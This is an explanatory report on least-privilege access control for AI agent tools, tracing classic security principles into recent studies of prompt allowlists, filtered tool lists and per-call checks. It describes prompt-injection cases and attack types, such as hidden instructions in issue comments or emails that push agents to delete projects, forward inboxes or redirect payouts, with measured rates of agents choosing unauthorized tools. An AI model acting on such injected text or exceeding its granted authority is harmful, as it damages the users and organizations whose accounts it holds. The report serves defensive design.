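# Least-privilege access control for AI agent tools, enforced outside the orchestrator

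## Agents, tools and the idea of least privilege

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, which are programs that search the web, read email, edit files, run code or make payments. The model only produces text. A second program, the orchestrator, prompts the model, reads the tool calls it proposes, sends them to the tools and returns the results so that the model can propose a next step. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, similarly define agentic computing as models that act for people by calling tools in a loop.

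Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may do what to which resource. It matters for agents because the orchestrator often holds far more authority than any one task needs. An agent assigned to post a comment may also be able to delete the project the comment belongs to. Least-privilege access control attaches permissions to each tool, and a component outside the agent's control checks every call against them. This limits the damage if the model makes a mistake or an attacker misleads it. Most of these ideas date from the 1970s and 1980s, when the untrusted party was a programmer at a shared computer.

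### One tool call from request to effect

Christodorescu and colleagues take as their example a user who tells an agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". GitLab is a service where programmers keep code and discuss faults and plans in numbered threads called issues. The request goes through roughly these steps:

1. The user types the request. Through a GitLab account, the user can read and write in every project the account belongs to.
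2. The orchestrator puts the request into a prompt, together with earlier conversation and descriptions of the available tools, and sends the prompt to the model. Only text has moved so far, and text confers no authority over GitLab.
3. The model returns a tool call, which is a structured request made of a tool's name and argument values: here a commenting tool, the number 745 and the words of the comment. This is still only a proposal.
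4. The orchestrator attaches a credential and sends the call on. For an agent that works in a browser, the credential is the user's logged-in session. An agent that reaches GitLab through a programming interface would use an access token instead, a secret string that GitLab accepts as proof of who is asking. Authority enters at this step.
5. GitLab checks the credential, finds that the account may comment on issue 745 and posts the comment. Nothing in the credential shows whether the call came from the user's wish, a mistake by the model or a stranger's text.
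6. The orchestrator adds the result to the model's context, meaning the text the model works from, and the loop continues.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used protocol through which agents discover and call tools. A sample call published with its July 2026 version names a tool, `search`, and gives it one argument, the query "otters" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In that version the tool's name also appears in a header, so a gateway between the orchestrator and the tool can authorize on the name without parsing the body, which holds the arguments. The sample also includes a client name, "my-app", but the client supplies this itself, so it doesn't prove the client's identity, and authorization in MCP depends on separate credentials.

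A person or program can still refuse the call between steps 3 and 4. The draft specification of AG-UI, a protocol that connects agents to the applications people use, describes the division of labour as "the agent proposes, the application disposes". The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends but does not require that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and it leaves the design of the interaction open. If no person or program refuses, the call runs with the full authority of the credential.

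That authority is usually much broader than the task requires. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, the GitLab task needs permission to open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but nothing else in GitLab or the browser session. Using any authority beyond that is privilege escalation, which means acting with more authority than the task or the requester was meant to have. Researchers who study multi-agent systems define the term more formally. A clerk who gets into the payroll with a stolen password escalates privilege, and so does an agent that was supposed to post a comment but deletes a project, even though GitLab's own rules let the account do both.

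### Indirect prompt injection

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a comment under issue 745. The user's request and the attacker's text arrive in the same context, and models do not reliably keep them apart. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that agents also need to act on what they read to do honest work. An agent asked to summarize issue 745 may find that it depends on another issue and sensibly decide to summarize both. They distinguish this from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. They also warn that defences which rely on the model to spot and ignore malicious instructions can fail against attackers who adapt. A prudent access-control design therefore assumes that the model will sometimes propose the tool call an attacker wants.

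The same paper reviews eleven real attacks on products such as Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and the coding agent Devin, and lists the security principles each one violated. It lists least privilege for at least four of them. Most of the eleven also involved information flowing where it should not have, which tighter permissions on individual tools may not prevent.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

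The standard statement of the principle is from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of programs that can interact in privileged ways, which leaves fewer to audit after a misuse. They compared the principle to the military rule of "need-to-know".

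In one of their examples, an airline reservation clerk can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply, while a boarding clerk can also print the passenger list for the flights in that clerk's charge. The airline may want to keep the list from the reservation clerk so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management. The restriction follows from what the job requires and has little to do with whether the clerk is honest.

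Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "principal" for an entity to which a system grants authority and which it holds accountable. One person can have several principals. For example, someone responsible for valuable files may do unrelated work under a second principal that has no access to those files. The same reasoning suggests that an agent should have its own principal, with less authority than the user it works for. An agent that borrows the user's session lacks this separation, and the services it calls will log its actions under the user's name.

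Least privilege is of little use if some requests go unchecked, so it needs a companion principle, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder called this the primary underpinning of a protection system. They said it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request and applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. They also said designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed.

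These are two of the paper's eight principles, none of which Saltzer and Schroeder regarded as absolute. They treated a violation as a symptom of possible trouble and a reason to review the design. A third principle, fail-safe defaults, affects how the other two work in practice. If a system denies everything its rules don't permit, a mistake in the rules tends to block legitimate work, which people notice quickly. A mistake in a system that permits everything its rules don't forbid tends to allow something that should have been blocked, and normal use may never reveal it.

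### The reference monitor

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described a component that performs the checks complete mediation requires. The study was for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Earlier defences had concentrated on keeping outsiders away from the machine, but Anderson assumed a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could run arbitrary programs. An agent under prompt injection presents a similar problem, because the attacker's instructions reach a process that has already logged in.

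Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a checker that compares every attempt to use a program, file or device with a list of authorized uses. An implementation has to meet three requirements:

- It must be tamper-proof. If the programs it controls can alter it, its decisions are worthless.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program for which the check is suspended becomes part of the security machinery, and then has to be tamper-proof and open to analysis itself.
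- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it decides correctly in every case.

Anderson examined the HIS 635, a computer of the time, and its operating system, GCOS III, to show how a real system falls short. The hardware had a register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory, a simple form of reference monitoring. But a program had to call the operating system's supervisor to read or write data on a device, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always in force. The supervisor could not serve as the monitor itself, because with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely. The system was also open to tampering, since several teams had already broken in.

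The orchestrator is somewhat like the supervisor. It acts for the user based on the model's proposals, and it holds credentials that the model does not. If the permission check is one function inside a large orchestrator, Anderson's questions about size and tampering apply to the whole program.

Anderson observed that when a team of hired attackers fails to break a system, its security is still unknown. He also made clear that the reference monitor depends on other safeguards to identify every user correctly, protect communications and premises, and ensure that the hardware works.

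### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. "Trusted" here means that the claim depends on these components, whether or not they are trustworthy. A fault anywhere else may cause problems, but it should not give anyone more authority than the policy allows. Designers try to keep the trusted computing base small because they have to examine every part of it.

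Which components belong in the trusted computing base depends on the claim being made. If the claim is that an agent cannot delete a GitLab project, and its access token carries no right to delete, the claim depends on GitLab's permission check and on whatever issued the token. Any deletion the model proposes will fail. If the claim is that the agent's comment will be accurate, the model is in the trusted computing base whatever the token allows.

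Christodorescu and colleagues see the unpredictability of models as a basic difficulty with agents. Conventional trusted components, such as an operating system's kernel, behave predictably. When the instruction "never do X" exists only in a model's training or prompt, the model becomes part of the trusted computing base, even though it will only probably comply. A model that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorized requests still fails to refuse 1%, and attackers can search for inputs that produce those failures. No one can currently prove that a model will always enforce a policy, and the researchers think it may be impossible to build provable defences that rely on one. The alternative is to remove the model from the trusted computing base for as many claims as possible, by giving the decision to an ordinary program whose answer does not depend on how persuasive the text in the context is.

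### The access matrix

That program needs a statement of who may do what. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, presented this as a table with a row for each domain (roughly, each party that can hold access) and a column for each protected object. Each cell lists the kinds of access the party has to the object. The matrix below is a table of this kind for the GitLab example. Its second agent has the task of summarizing issue 745, a follow-up task taken from Christodorescu and colleagues.

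| Principal | Read issue | Post comment | Delete project |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Any issue in own projects | Any issue in own projects | Own projects |
| Agent posting the comment | Issue 745 | Issue 745 | No |
| Agent summarizing the issue | Issue 745 | No | No |

Most cells in a realistic matrix are empty, so systems rarely store the whole table. Lampson described two ways to store it more compactly. One is to keep each column with its object as an access control list (ACL). The ACL for "Post comment" contains the user and the commenting agent. The other is to keep each row with its principal as a capability list. Each entry is a capability, an unforgeable token that names a resource and grants authority over it. The summarizing agent's list has one entry, for reading issue 745.

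Some recent papers swap the rows and columns of this table. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) puts resources in the rows and agents in the columns, so an ACL is a row. In this report, rows always stand for principals and columns for tools.

Saltzer and Schroeder compared an access control list (ACL) to a shop clerk who looks up a customer's name on a list of credit customers, and a capability system to a lock that opens for anyone with the right key. The clerk has to know who is asking, but the key works however its holder got it, which makes it harder to say afterwards who was accountable. They noted that most real systems combine the two, with a list that people can read and edit at the top and temporary tickets underneath.

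Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) that ACLs and capabilities differ in ways the access matrix doesn't show. The matrix records permissions at one moment, but not how they may change or how a program refers to a resource. In an ACL system, a program names a resource, for instance by its file name, and the authority to use it is recorded elsewhere. A capability carries the name and the authority together.

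### The compiler that overwrote the bills

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a story he calls nearly true, from about eleven years earlier. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler (a program that translates source code into runnable form) in a directory named SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there called STAT. To allow this, the staff gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX. Users could also give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output.

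The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler requested write access to BILL, and the operating system allowed it because the compiler had its license. The debugging output destroyed the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found problems with each. The compiler could not refuse to write files in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It could not refuse everything in SYSX, since some users had legitimate access to that directory. A special rule for BILL would have left the other sensitive files exposed. The staff added a way for the compiler to specify whether it was using its own authority or the user's, but some applications needed more than two authorities, and files were not the only resource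 that needed protection. The last version of the file-opening rules that Hardy wrote down contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from both its license and whoever ran it, with no way to specify which to use for a given file. A confused deputy is a program tricked in this way into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. Complete mediation would not have helped, because the operating system did check the request, which was valid under its rules. Applying least privilege by limiting the license to STAT would have protected the billing records, but Hardy pointed out that a user could still have named STAT and ruined the statistics.

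Miller and colleagues attribute the problem partly to ambient authority, which they define as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". Unix file permissions are an example. A program asks to open a file by name, without presenting a particular credential, and the request succeeds or fails according to the account the program runs under. Hardy's solution was to give the compiler a capability for STAT and have the user pass it another capability for the debugging file. A user without a capability for BILL could not have passed one to the compiler. Miller and colleagues add that a program using capabilities can still be confused if it carelessly tries every capability it holds until one works.

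An agent working in a user's GitLab session is exposed to the same trick. It acts with the user's authority, but a stranger can use a comment to direct it to any target the user's account can reach. The agent is in one respect more exposed than the compiler, because injected text may influence both which tool it calls and the arguments it passes. Hardy's user could choose only the file, since the compiler's code fixed what would happen to it.

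Hiding the credential from the model solves only part of this. Subramanian and Sengupta propose keeping an agent's keys in a secure module outside the model's context, so that injected text cannot get the model to reveal them. This is worth doing, but an attacker who can steer an agent does not need to see its credential, just as the user at Tymshare did not need to steal the compiler's license. They also propose writing limits into the capability tokens that agents present to services, which narrows what a misled agent can reach. For example, under the commenting agent's row in the matrix above, an instruction hidden in issue 745 could not make the agent delete the project, but it could still change what the agent posts under that issue.

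## Telling the model, hiding the tool and checking the call

Suppose the owner of the GitLab project wants to make sure the commenting agent never deletes it. The owner could write "do not delete projects" in the prompt, or leave the deletion tool off the list that the orchestrator shows the model. The owner could also put a program in front of GitLab that checks every call, including its arguments, and blocks those the rules don't permit. Choosing which tools an agent sees is called tool exposure, or capability gating in some papers. Per-call authorization means deciding whether to allow a specific call with its argument values.

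People often treat these controls as weaker and stronger versions of the same thing, but they stop different things.

| Control | What it stops | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Calls the model decides not to make after reading it | Any call the credential permits, if the model errs or an attacker persuades it |
| Filtered list of tools | Selection of a tool from outside the list | Harmful use of the visible tools, and calls to hidden tools by name if nothing checks the name |
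| Per-call authorization | Calls whose tool or argument values break a rule | Harmful calls that satisfy every rule |

### Three controls in one product

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does all three. Developers can write instructions in a file named CLAUDE.md, which the model reads. These instructions shape what the model tries to do, but they don't change what Claude Code permits. A deny rule with only a tool's name, such as `Bash` (the tool that runs shell commands), removes the tool from the model's context. A deny rule with a pattern, such as `Bash(rm *)`, leaves the tool visible but blocks matching calls, in this case commands that delete files.

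A reader can't tell from a sentence in CLAUDE.md whether anything other than the model will act on it. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files and estimated how many of their security rules a built-in control could enforce without extra code. A deny rule can enforce "Never run npm publish" by matching the command, but no built-in control can enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because the built-in rules match commands and file paths, not the contents of a commit. Under Yan's strictest standard, 4.4% of the rules had a matching control. Under looser standards, 14% to 17% did.

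These percentages don't measure how many projects are unprotected. Yan's method searched for words such as "never" and "must", and it found about two thirds of the security rules in a sample of complete files. Some teams may also enforce their rules with scanners or scripts that Yan did not examine.

### How far an instruction goes

An instruction can work well when nobody is trying to mislead the model. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 720 harmless requests in eight areas, including banking and healthcare, and compared the tools each model called with the smallest set that would satisfy the request. An agent asked to check a balance, for example, doesn't need to fetch the transaction history. All seven models made unnecessary tool calls, about 0.7 per request on average. When the prompt listed exactly the tools required, the unnecessary calls disappeared,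 and the models still called 95% of the tools they needed.

The researchers could write that list because they already knew the minimal set of tools for each request, which an operator rarely does. When they added tools that the request did not need, unnecessary calls rose roughly in proportion. On the less specific requests, asking the model to justify each planned call slightly raised the ratio of tools called to tools needed, from 2.28 to 2.42. Having the model then remove the calls it could not justify lowered the ratio to 1.68, but also removed some needed calls.

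*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) found that defences written into the prompt worked against attacks on some models but not others. In one set of 14,294 trials, its measured rate of deletion calls ranged from 1.21% to 20.2% depending on the scoring rule.

### An instruction against a filtered list

Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, compared an instruction with a filtered list on the same tasks. The experiment used a registry of 507 tools in MCP format, covering services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack. Each tool had a tag for its domain, such as payments, messaging or analytics, and each agent had permission to use the tools of one domain. Uppala wrote 200 tasks that pushed the agent towards a tool from another domain, with 50 tasks of each of four types:

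- **Direct injection** openly asks for the forbidden operation. An agent for customer records, for instance, receives a request to update a client's record and charge the client's card.
- **Indirect instruction** implies the operation without naming it. An analytics agent learns that an audit found users with improper access, and that someone should revoke it.
- **Role escalation** claims special authority. A message to an analytics agent claims to come from the chief financial officer and demands an urgent refund.
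- **Multi-step deception** starts with a legitimate step. A developer agent has to merge a code change and then "validate" it by charging a test account.

The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two small models with public weights, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model attempted every task under three conditions. With no guidance, it received between 71 and 182 tools from both domains and no instruction about which to use. In the prompted condition, it received the same tools, but the prompt named each authorized tool and forbade all others "regardless of how the task is framed". In the filtered condition, a proxy (a program between the agent and the tools) removed the unauthorized tools from the list before the model received it. Uppala measured the share of tasks in which the model selected an unauthorized tool.

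| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Filtered list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

According to the abstract, the rates of 48% to 68% occurred even when the models had explicit instructions, but the experiment gave none in that condition. The first column therefore shows how strongly the tasks pulled the models towards the wrong tool, not how often the models disobeyed.

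The rates in the second column vary a great deal. Role escalation was the most effective attack on Claude Haiku 4.5, which selected an unauthorized tool in 96% of those tasks without guidance and in 22% with the allowlist. Qwen 2.5 7B did worst on indirect instructions, where the allowlist did not help. Its rate was 52% without the allowlist and 58% with it, a difference of three tasks.

Uppala concludes that an operator cannot predict from a model's general ability whether it will obey an allowlist. Three models are too few to establish that, though they show that the same prompt can work far better on one model than on another. Uppala also tried only one prompt template, so better wording might lower the rates.

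### What forced tool choice does to the rates

The main experiment required the model to return a tool call every time. Many of the tasks asked for something that no authorized tool could do. The sensible response to such a request is to decline or ask a question, but the model could do neither, so it could obey the allowlist only by calling an irrelevant tool. The rates therefore probably overstate how often the same model would select an unauthorized tool if it could answer in text.

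Forced choice may also help explain why Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 both scored 0% on multi-step deception with the allowlist. Those tasks begin with a legitimate step, so a model that obeyed the allowlist had a suitable tool to call. Uppala's explanation is that the two-step structure made the unauthorized action easier to distinguish from the authorized one.

Uppala also ran a test with automatic tool choice, which allowed a model to return no call. It included 100 requests that the agent's authorized tools could not satisfy. When the allowlist was the only control, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call on 99 of them, so it can have selected an unauthorized tool at most once. If these requests gave the model as much reason to select an unauthorized tool as the original tasks did, forced choice accounts for much of its 11.5%. Qwen 2.5 7B made no call on 35 requests and Llama 3.1 8B on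 only 13. Uppala does not report how many of the remaining calls went to unauthorized tools, so the test does not directly measure how forced choice affected the main result.

### Why the filtered rate is zero

The 0% in the last column follows from the design, because a model that must choose from a list cannot choose a tool that isn't on it. The result would be the same for any model and any wording of the task. Uppala also describes it as 0% "by construction".

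For the same reason, the trials could not have revealed a mistake in the tags, which determine both what the proxy hides and what counts as unauthorized. If someone had mistakenly tagged a payments tool as analytics, the analytics agent would have seen it, and the experiment would have scored its use as authorized. The case for filtering rests on the argument that a model can't select a tool it can't see. The measured rates show how much an operator risks by relying on the prompt instead.

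Filtering also doesn't ensure that the model uses the remaining tools sensibly. In the test with automatic tool choice, Llama 3.1 8B still returned a tool call for 71 of the 100 requests that none of its authorized tools could satisfy.

### Why the proxy checks twice

Uppala's proxy first checks access at discovery, when the agent asks which tools exist. The agent presents a signed token containing its role, and the proxy looks up which tags that role may use and returns only the matching tools. The proxy checks again at invocation, comparing the tool's tags with the role before passing the call on.

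The second check is necessary because a model can name a tool it has never seen, either by inventing a plausible name or by copying one from an injected instruction. A server that applied its policy only when listing tools would run such a call. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access, which here means every tool call, even if the server has already filtered the list.

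Claude Code has a similar problem when a developer denies a tool mid-session. The model has already read the tool's description by then, and removing the tool from the list cannot undo that. Anthropic says the denial applies from the model's next tool call.

Even two checks protect only the calls that pass through them. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes tests of two agent runtimes that had an external gateway but kept their own shell, file and web tools switched on. It reports that the model performed the sensitive action through these built-in tools and never called the gateway.

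### The right tool with the wrong values

Uppala's invocation check covers only whether a role may use a tool. A payments agent may use the refund tool, so the proxy will pass on its request to refund any amount to any recipient.

Hiding tools by name is even less precise when one tool does many jobs. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* documentation lists `stripe_api_write`, a single tool through which an agent can create a customer, cancel a subscription or issue a refund. Hiding it removes all of these functions, so an operator who wants to allow only some of them must show the tool and restrict its use with another control, such as the permissions on the agent's key.

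A tool's schema, the formal description of the arguments it accepts, does not solve the problem either. It can require the amount to be a whole number and the account to be a string of text, but an attacker's account number meets these requirements just as the merchant's does. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes syntactic validity from semantic authorization. A call is syntactically valid if it fits the tool's interface, and semantically authorized if the task, purpose and destination permit both the operation and the information it carries.

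*ToolFence* (2026) builds this separation into its design. A reviewer can approve the use of a tool before knowing the exact arguments, but the values in each later call must still match the approved plan. For example, the plan can require a value to come from a particular field of an earlier tool's result. The model may freely choose only the arguments that do not affect authority.

Per-call authorization could require the GitLab agent to post every comment on issue 745. An injected instruction to comment on another issue would then fail, even though the agent needs the commenting tool and the tool's schema accepts any issue number. The comment's wording is much harder to constrain with a fixed rule.

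### An audit of three frameworks

Developers usually build orchestrators on frameworks, which supply the code that takes a model's proposed call and runs the tool. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited specific versions of the public code of two general agent frameworks, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment services. The audit examined whether, by default, anything checks a call's argument values against a policy before the tool runs and blocks the call if the check fails.

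All three control tool exposure by default, and none authorizes argument values by default. The code paths differ in detail:

- **LangChain and LangGraph** look up the tool by the name the model supplied, generally check that the arguments have the right shape, and run it. LangChain has callbacks that let other code observe the process, but a callback's return value does not act as a veto. A developer can add a step that asks a person for approval.
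- **LlamaIndex** checks that a tool with the given name exists and then calls it with the model's arguments. If no such tool exists, the framework tells the model so and does not treat the attempt as a security event.
- **The Stripe Agent Toolkit** has a fixed list of permitted actions, and the operator can also limit the Stripe key it uses. Within those limits, it forwards the model's values for the amount, currency, customer and other fields.

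Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the consequence with real LangChain tools connected to a simulated merchant account. A fixed output, standing in for a compromised model, contained a call to change the merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's normal dispatch code made the change. ScopeGate, a checker that Mellafe Zuvic built, blocked the same call because the new account was not on the operator's allowlist.

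The demonstration used a fixed output, so it shows how the framework handles a bad call, not how often models propose one. Mellafe Zuvic cites a companion test of 27 models for that rate, in which the attacks presented the dangerous action as part of the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorized call in about 60% of trials and the 15 flagship models in about 19%, with high outliers in both groups. The trials ran in a sandbox, and no harmful action took effect.

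Mellafe Zuvic does not claim to have found a vulnerability in the formal sense. The audit covered only public code, tested no live service and left out the internals of Stripe's hosted server.

### Whether the check is the integrator's job

Frameworks leave this check to the integrator, the developer who connects the framework to real tools and accounts. Mellafe Zuvic accepts that this is the documented design. The design is reasonable because writing the rules requires knowledge of the business. LangChain's developers can't know which accounts a particular merchant trusts or how large a refund its support staff may issue.

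Integrators can add the check. Stripe's *Guardrails for money movement* shows how to connect Stripe's tools to the agent framework Portia AI, with a hook that pauses every refund until a person approves it. *langchain-tool-guard*, an add-on for LangChain, can restrict a web-fetching tool to listed domains and a file-reading tool to one folder. Its developers warn that it does not prevent prompt injection.

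The reply explains who has to write the rules, but not what should happen when nobody has written any. The audited frameworks run the call in that case, although Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults favours blocking it. The audit did not examine how many deployed applications add their own check.

### Changes since the audit

Stripe set December 2026 as the date from which its hosted server would stop accepting full-access keys and ordinary restricted keys. An agent must now connect either with a key that Stripe has marked as an agent key or through OAuth, a standard way for a user to grant a program limited access. According to Stripe's *Restricted API keys* guide, a request returns an error if its key lacks the required permission. This protection holds even if an attacker has misled the model, but the permissions cover types of operation, so a key that may create refunds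 does not by itself prevent fraudulent ones.

Stripe relies partly on people for that. Its server marks creating a refund and sending money as actions that need human confirmation. An account can also require approval before a refund or payment goes ahead. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* lists some actions, including payouts, that can require approval only when the request comes from an agent key. A person approves each call individually, so this is closer to per-call authorization than a restricted key is. Unlike the check in Mellafe Zuvic's audit, it depends on a person's judgment instead of a fixed rule. These measures apply to Stripe's services and don't change how LangChain or LlamaIndex handles calls to other tools.

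Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on Claude Code, checks each tool call before it runs. The call goes first to any hooks the developer has written, which can refuse it. Anthropic specifies that deny rules apply even if a hook approves the call. Developers can therefore use hooks to check argument values and block calls, but they still have to supply the rules about accounts and amounts.

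There is little evidence on whether the general frameworks have changed their defaults. Later in the year, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) wrote in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that framework defaults still lag behind the available designs for access control, but they relied on Mellafe Zuvic's June audit and did not repeat it on newer versions.

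## How an access rule on a tool decides a call

An integrator who adds a check on argument values also has to write the rules it applies. Each rule specifies when a principal may make a particular tool call. Before the tool runs, the enforcement point compares the proposed call with the rules and allows or blocks it. For the agent that comments on GitLab issue 745, a full rule would specify the agent, the commenting tool and the issue number. It might also limit the agent to one post, made while the user's task is open.

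### What a rule can refer to

*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an access-control server whose rules can refer to the agent's identity, the tool's attributes, the call's arguments, the addresses the call would reach and the session's history. The server allows the call, denies it or sends it to a person for review.

The enforcement point can read the tool's name and arguments from the call, but any other information must come from another source. In AgentGuard, the agent's side supplies the identity, role and trust level, so a rule that depends on the trust level is only as reliable as the program that reports it.

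A limit on how often an agent may do something requires a record of earlier calls. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who authorizes the purchase of one item. The agent delegates the job to two purchasing agents and permits each to buy one. Both obey their limits, but the user ends up with two items. A single agent can also buy two if the shop completes its order but the request times out, and the agent orders again.

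Zhou and Zhang propose a shared record in which an agent reserves an item before ordering it. The program must check the remaining quantity and make the reservation in one indivisible step, or two agents could both reserve the last item. A retry should carry the same identifier as the original order so that the shop can recognize the repeat. These are standard techniques in distributed systems, but Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may respond to a timeout by changing the arguments or switching tools, so that the second attempt no longer matches the first.

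### Names, roles and attributes

An ACL, which lists principals by name, is precise, but someone has to edit it whenever an agent joins or leaves.

Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles and assigns roles to principals, as Uppala's proxy did. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) gives every coding agent one tier with a fixed list of tools. An agent in the "readonly" tier can read and search files. A "scribe" can also write, but only under the paths assigned to it. Neither tier includes the shell. If an agent's configuration breaks the rules of its tier, installation fails and the agent never runs.

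A role stays the same from one task to the next, so an agent with a commenting role could comment on every issue in the project even when its task concerns only issue 745. Attribute-based access control instead compares properties of the principal, the tool, the resource and the circumstances. One rule could let any commenting agent post on the issue named in its task. The difficulty is obtaining correct values for the attributes.

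*MetaPermit* (2026) uses a language model to supply them. The model judges, among other things, whether the tool and the arguments each suit the user's goal, and a fixed sequence of rules turns those judgments into a decision. In a banking example, the user wants to send a refund, so the money-transfer tool is appropriate. But an attacker has chosen the recipient, so the rule on arguments blocks the transfer. Nobody had to list acceptable recipients beforehand, but the model's judgment is now part of the trusted computing base. An attacker who can mislead the model about the arguments can get the call through even when the rules work correctly.

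### From arguments to resources

The GitLab rule is easy to write because one argument identifies the issue. In other applications, the arguments may not correspond as directly to the things a user wants to protect. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) therefore defines a permission as a set of resources plus an action, such as "create" on the calendar for October 15, 2026. Without something like this, a user who wants an agent to add one event has to give it access to the whole calendar interface, including permission to change existing events.

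In AC4A, each application arranges its resources in a tree, where, for example, a year contains months and a month contains days. The application also supplies a function that works out which permissions a call needs. For each action, AC4A subtracts the resources covered by the granted permissions from those the call needs. It allows the call only if nothing remains for any action.

The application also supplies the subtraction function, and the safety of the check depends on it. AC4A blocks some legitimate calls if the function overstates what remains, and allows unauthorized calls if the function understates it. Sharma and Grossman say the function is safe if it never returns resources outside the original need. That condition isn't sufficient, because a function that always returned nothing would meet it and let an agent with any grant for an action apply that action to every resource.

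### Progent's rules

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give a compact language for rules on tool calls. Each rule has this form:

`effect tool when { conditions }, fallback action`

The effect is either `allow` or `forbid`. The conditions are true-or-false expressions about the tool's arguments, and all of them must hold for the rule to apply. They can compare values, test whether a value is in a list, measure a list's length or match text against a pattern. The fallback determines whether, after a refusal, Progent stops the agent, prompts the user, or returns a message so that the agent can try something else.

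Progent checks a call in four steps:

1. It selects the rules for the tool that the model named.
2. It puts the forbid rules before the allow rules.
3. It substitutes the actual argument values into each rule's conditions. The first rule whose conditions all hold decides the call.
4. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

A call runs only if at least one allow rule matches it and no forbid rule does. This check doesn't use a language model, although Progent uses one to draft the rules and revise them during a task.

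In the running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The list includes summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack account. By the time the agent reads those emails, the policy contains four allow rules. One permits `read_emails` only for the 20 most recent messages, and another permits `send_slack_msg` only if the recipient is `alice`, the user's own Slack name. One of the emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address, and the model proposes a call to `send_email`. Progent finds no rule for that tool and blocks the call. The agent then posts its summary to Slack, which the policy allows.

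The Slack rule accepts any text in the message body, so, as with the GitLab comment, it limits where the summary goes but not what the summary contains.

Progent's rules also cannot refer to the caller's identity or the number of earlier calls. The policy as a whole applies to an agent working on a task, and the same call gets the same decision until the policy changes.

### Organization-wide rules and task rules

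An organization usually has some restrictions that should hold whatever the user asks for. Progent calls these generic policies and checks them first. If a generic rule allows or forbids the call, that result stands. Progent checks the task's rules only if no generic rule applies, so a task rule cannot undo a generic prohibition.

A task rule cannot narrow a generic permission. If the organization allows an agent to read any file, a task rule that forbids reading the payroll file has no effect, because the generic policy has already decided the call. Organizations that apply generic policies first should keep their generic allow rules narrow.

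Shi and colleagues also state that the two policies together never allow a call that the generic policy alone would not allow. The published procedure guarantees this only for calls that the generic policy explicitly forbids. When no generic rule applies to a call, the task's rules decide it, and they may allow it.

*Trident* (2026) places an outer limit on the calls a user can approve. Before deployment, an administrator writes a root policy covering every call that any task in a given domain may need, and neither the agent nor the user can change it. A narrower policy, the task ceiling, limits which calls the agent can make without approval for the current request. The user can approve a call that exceeds the ceiling, but not one that exceeds the root policy.

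Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that require it to ask the user, then allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. A more specific rule gets no preference, and Anthropic specifies that an allow rule cannot make an exception to a deny rule. For example, if a developer denies `Bash(aws *)`, which covers every command for Amazon's cloud service, a separate rule allowing `aws s3 ls` has no effect. This is inconvenient for a developer who wants to permit one harmless command, but it prevents anyone from weakening a prohibition by adding a permission elsewhere.

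*Agentao* (2026), a runtime for agents that use tools, combines safety checks, restrictions for a single run, user rules and defaults. It is designed to deny some operations before it applies the ordinary rules, and to prevent broad allow rules from overriding the restrictions on a particular task.

### When a fact is missing

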